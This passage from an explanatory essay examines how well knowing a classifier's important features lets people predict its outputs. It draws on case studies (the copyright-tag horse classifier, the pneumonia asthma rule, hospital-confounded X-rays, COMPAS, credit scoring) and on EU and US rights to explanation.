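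A further control would give the simulator an explanation of a different classifier that had produced the same outputs on the texts being explained. If the simulator predicted just as well, the explanation would have helped by describing the task rather than the particular classifier. Mayne and colleagues made a similar swap with self-explanations, and the small advantage that remained after it is better evidence of knowledge about the target than the whole gain. The simulators in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of the concepts. In Mayne and colleagues' study, however, the stronger simulators gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones, because they already predicted more of the answers without them.

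## Case reports from image recognition, medicine, criminal justice and lending

Much of the best-known evidence about classifiers comes from case reports, in which someone examined a particular system and found that it relied on an unexpected feature. Few people write up a classifier that uses sensible features, so these reports can't show how often classifiers rely on unexpected ones. Investigators usually name the feature and show a few outputs that it explains, but they seldom ask anyone to predict the output for a new input. Still, the details often show how well someone who knew the feature could have predicted the classifier's outputs.

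### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small patterns in an image. Both were very accurate on the test photographs. The researchers drew heatmaps, which divide a classifier's score for an image among the image's pixels. For one horse photograph, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source.

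About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and other photographs generally did not. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants of the competition that used these photographs overlooked the tags for many years. Researchers call classifiers that rely on such cues "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that could supposedly count.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the tag's effect by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in the label "horse" but hardly changed the neural network's output. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

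Here, knowing one feature does help a person predict single outputs, including errors. Someone relying on belief projection would wrongly expect "car" for the tagged Ferrari, but someone who knows about the tag could expect "horse". This is because the tag can outweigh everything else in the picture, much as snow did in the husky and wolf experiment. The edited photograph showed that the tag could do this, which a ranking with the tag in first place would not have shown. One example doesn't establish how often a tag is enough to decide the output, although the researchers give others.

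Knowing about the tag doesn't explain how the classifier handled the four fifths of horse photographs without it. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's heatmaps by similarity, using a method they call Spectral Relevance Analysis, and found four strategies for recognising horses. Two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. A third relied on the horse and rider, and the fourth on wooden hurdles and other things found at riding events. A person who knows all four still can't be sure what the classifier will do with an untagged photograph of a horse standing alone in a field, or with a photograph of a hurdle and no horse.

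An average heatmap would have hidden these differences. The researchers give the example of ships, which a neural network may recognise by the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow. In an average over many pictures, the most important region is just the centre of the image.

The neural network had also learned to use an unexpected cue, the padding around pictures of aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of other pictures, and for aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only after grouping the heatmaps automatically. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a single heatmap can be enough to reveal a fault such as the copyright tag, but this depends on a person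 recognising the highlighted region as irrelevant, and a strip of sky beside an aeroplane doesn't look suspicious.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

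The rule described a real pattern in the data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that asthma patients with pneumonia received fast and aggressive treatment, which reduced their risk below that of other patients. If a hospital had sent them home because their predicted risk was low, they would not have received the treatment that reduced it.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients, although nobody had seen the asthma rule in them. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that the networks had learned from the same data as the rules, so they had probably learned the same pattern. They might also have learned other harmful patterns that the rules had missed. Knowing about the asthma pattern was enough to make the networks look dangerous, but not to identify which patients they would have sent home.

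Caruana and his colleagues later fitted a generalized additive model to pneumonia data. A doctor can see from the model that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and can remove asthma's contribution. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, lists other surprising patterns found with the model, including lower risk for patients with a history of heart disease or chest pain.

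Even in this model, knowing that asthma lowers the predicted risk isn't enough to predict a decision. Suppose the hospital admits patients with a total above zero, and asthma contributes −0.5. A patient whose other features add up to 2.0 has a total of 1.5 and is still admitted, while one whose other features add up to 0.2 has a total of −0.3 and is sent home. Asthma changes the decision only for patients whose other features add up to more than 0 and at most 0.5. A doctor can identify these patients by adding up the contributions in the full model, but not from the asthma pattern alone.

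Doctors consider pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk. A doctor who relied on belief projection would expect the model to agree, and would be wrong about the patients it endangered.

The model's low risk score for asthma patients can be correct for a health insurer but dangerously wrong for a hospital. Caruana considers the original model correct for an insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual treatment. A hospital choosing whom to treat at home needs to know how likely a patient is to die without hospital treatment, and the data contained little evidence about that for asthma patients.

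### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the NIH, so an X-ray's source was a strong clue to the diagnosis. They showed that a network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly from the image alone.

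The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it. A network trained on images from both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those systems, but 0.82 on images from Indiana University. They also tested a rule that ignored the X-ray and scored each patient by their hospital system's pneumonia rate. This rule had an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images from the two systems.

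But the trivial rule can't distinguish between two patients at the same hospital, because it gives them the same score. The hospital can therefore be one of the most important features across the combined data without helping a radiologist at Mount Sinai predict which of today's patients the network will flag, though it might help the radiologist guess that the network will flag many patients there. At a third hospital, the network has no learned pneumonia rate to use, and it's unclear how it will treat the unfamiliar images.

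The evidence is also less direct than for the horse classifier, where Lapuschkin and colleagues could cut out the tag and watch the output change. Traces of a hospital may be spread across an entire X-ray, so it may not be possible to cut them out. Showing that a network can recognise the hospital doesn't show how much this affected a particular diagnosis, and the trivial rule shows only that a network could have scored well by recognising the hospital.

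A fall in accuracy on new data shows even less about individual cases. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) mentions a COVID-19 classifier whose accuracy fell from 87.68 to 56.16 per cent when researchers tested it on a second dataset. A doctor who knows this has good reason to distrust the classifier but can't tell which scans it will get wrong.

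In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays built on PubMedCLIP, a general-purpose model trained on medical images and their captions. They found that PubMedCLIP responded partly to text printed on the images, and that detection was less reliable for some groups of images than the overall accuracy suggested. A developer who builds a classifier on such a model can inherit this fault without having seen the images that caused it.

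### COMPAS and the prediction of reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial product that American courts and parole boards use to estimate whether a person will reoffend. Its developer keeps the exact calculation secret, so researchers have had to infer how it works from its scores.

Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a linear rule using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which they describe as having 137 features. COMPAS was correct about 65 per cent of the time. People recruited online who read short descriptions of the defendants were correct 62 per cent of the time individually and 67 per cent of the time by majority vote in a group.

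The developer objected that the risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the 137 answers are for assessing a person's needs, such as housing or treatment. Outsiders and the developer therefore disagreed even about how many features the score used.

COMPAS and the rule that uses only a defendant's age and convictions are about equally accurate, but they may still decide many cases differently. Two classifiers that are each wrong about 35 per cent of defendants can disagree about as many as 70 per cent, so equal accuracy doesn't show that someone who knows these two features can predict roughly what COMPAS will decide. Dressel and Farid reported that the group votes agreed with COMPAS on 692 of 1,000 defendants. If the mistakes made by the groups and by COMPAS had been independent, the two would have agreed on roughly 550, so their mistakes overlapped more than chance would predict.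 They still disagreed on 308 defendants, and since they were about equally accurate, each was right about roughly half of these. These figures compare COMPAS with people, and its agreement with the two-feature rule could be higher or lower.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but found that algorithms can outperform people under other conditions. Both studies asked people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, not what COMPAS would output, so neither tests forward simulation.

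#### How COMPAS uses age

A second COMPAS score estimates the risk of violent reoffending. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, who estimated that age accounts for roughly 60 per cent of this score. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds, and scores fell steeply between the ages of 18 and 30.

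A judge who knew only that age was the most important feature might get the direction of its effect wrong, because judges may treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who knew the direction would still not know the shape of the effect. Suppose the average risk score is 10 at age 18 and 5 at age 40. If it falls in a straight line, the average at 30 is about 7.3. If most of the fall happens before 30, the average at 30 might be 5.5. If scores above 6 count as high-risk, a typical 30-year-old is high-risk in the first case and low-risk in the second, although age may be the most important feature in both.

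In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a recidivism risk score, was biased against black defendants, based on an analysis that assumed a straight-line effect of age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, partially reconstructed COMPAS from its scores and concluded that the effect of age was probably curved, contrary to the developer's description. Once they subtracted a curved effect, the remainder of the score did not necessarily depend on race. This doesn't show that COMPAS treats racial groups equally in practice, since age and criminal history can differ between groups.

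The journal published several replies. Two researchers who worked for the developer disputed this account of COMPAS. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, praised the reconstruction in a comment excerpted in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*. Rudin, Wang and Coker's answer to the commentaries, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), discusses the wider problems of proprietary models. Outsiders can't fully settle the dispute about age without the formula. But specialists with thousands of scores disagreed about the most important feature, which shows how little they had learned about the calculation from knowing that the feature was important.

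#### Wrong inputs

A person also needs to know what input the classifier received. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, another of the replies, describes how a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez on the basis of an erroneous COMPAS score. Rodríguez had found a wrong answer on his questionnaire, but he couldn't show how much it had raised his score because the weights were secret. The list of questions was not enough for him to do counterfactual simulation, which here meant predicting what COMPAS would have output if the answer had been right.

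Such errors may be common. Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores, and suggested that the scores often rested on incorrect data. Without the formula, however, it is hard to rule out other reasons for the low scores. If the formula were public, a defendant could check both the inputs and the arithmetic.

### Credit scores and the reasons for a refusal

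The credit-scoring company FICO publishes the approximate importance of five kinds of information in its scores:

| Component | Importance |
|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% |
| Amounts owed | 30% |
| Length of credit history | 15% |
| New credit | 10% |
| Mix of credit types | 10% |

A borrower can learn from the table that paying on time matters a great deal. But it doesn't show how many points a late payment takes off a score, so nobody can calculate a score from it. FICO also warns that the percentages describe the general population and that each component's importance can vary from person to person.

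In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or to tell her that she can request them. It isn't enough to tell her that she didn't reach the required score. If the lender relied on a credit score from a consumer report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to see that score and the main factors that lowered it.

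The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender can choose the reasons when it uses a scoring system. One way is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the lender requires 300 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 | 155 | 5 |
| Amounts owed | 60 | 100 | 40 |
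| Length of credit history | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 250 | 300 | 50 |

Payment history carries the most points in this system, but the main reason for the refusal is the amount she owes.

She still can't tell from the reason what would get her approved. If she reduced her debts until she got the average score of 100 points for amounts owed, her total would be 290, and the lender would refuse her again. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to warn her about this, or even to explain how a factor counted against her.

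#### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. This phrase could refer to how a system works in general or how it was applied in one case. The EU Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it.

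The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she might not understand it. The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it would answer the question that Regulation B leaves open for the applicant with 250 points. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court handling the case, which then decides how much she may see.

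Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that also covers decisions people make using an AI system's output. RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the text. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and it applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, notes that using AI to assess a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk.

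The three sets of rules differ in how much they require about the system and about the decision:

| Rule | General logic | Single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (United States) | Not required | Principal reasons for the refusal |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Procedure and principles actually applied | How the person's own data led to the result |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | Role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure | Main elements of the decision |

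None of them requires an explanation that would let the applicant predict the next decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do so, an applicant would need to be able to check the inputs and see whether correcting them would change the result. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations are enough on their own. A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR.

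The starting date of Article 86 is also not entirely clear. The general rules of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, didn't postpone Article 86. But for the uses listed in Annex III, it postponed three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes these sections as covering the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the obligations of the companies involved. So the right to an explanation formally exists already, but it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't yet apply to credit scoring.

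Under the Omnibus, if a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the relevant date in Chapter III, the Act generally applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that keeps an old credit-scoring system unchanged might therefore not have to explain a refusal to an applicant under Article 86, even after December 2027. The applicant could still rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated.
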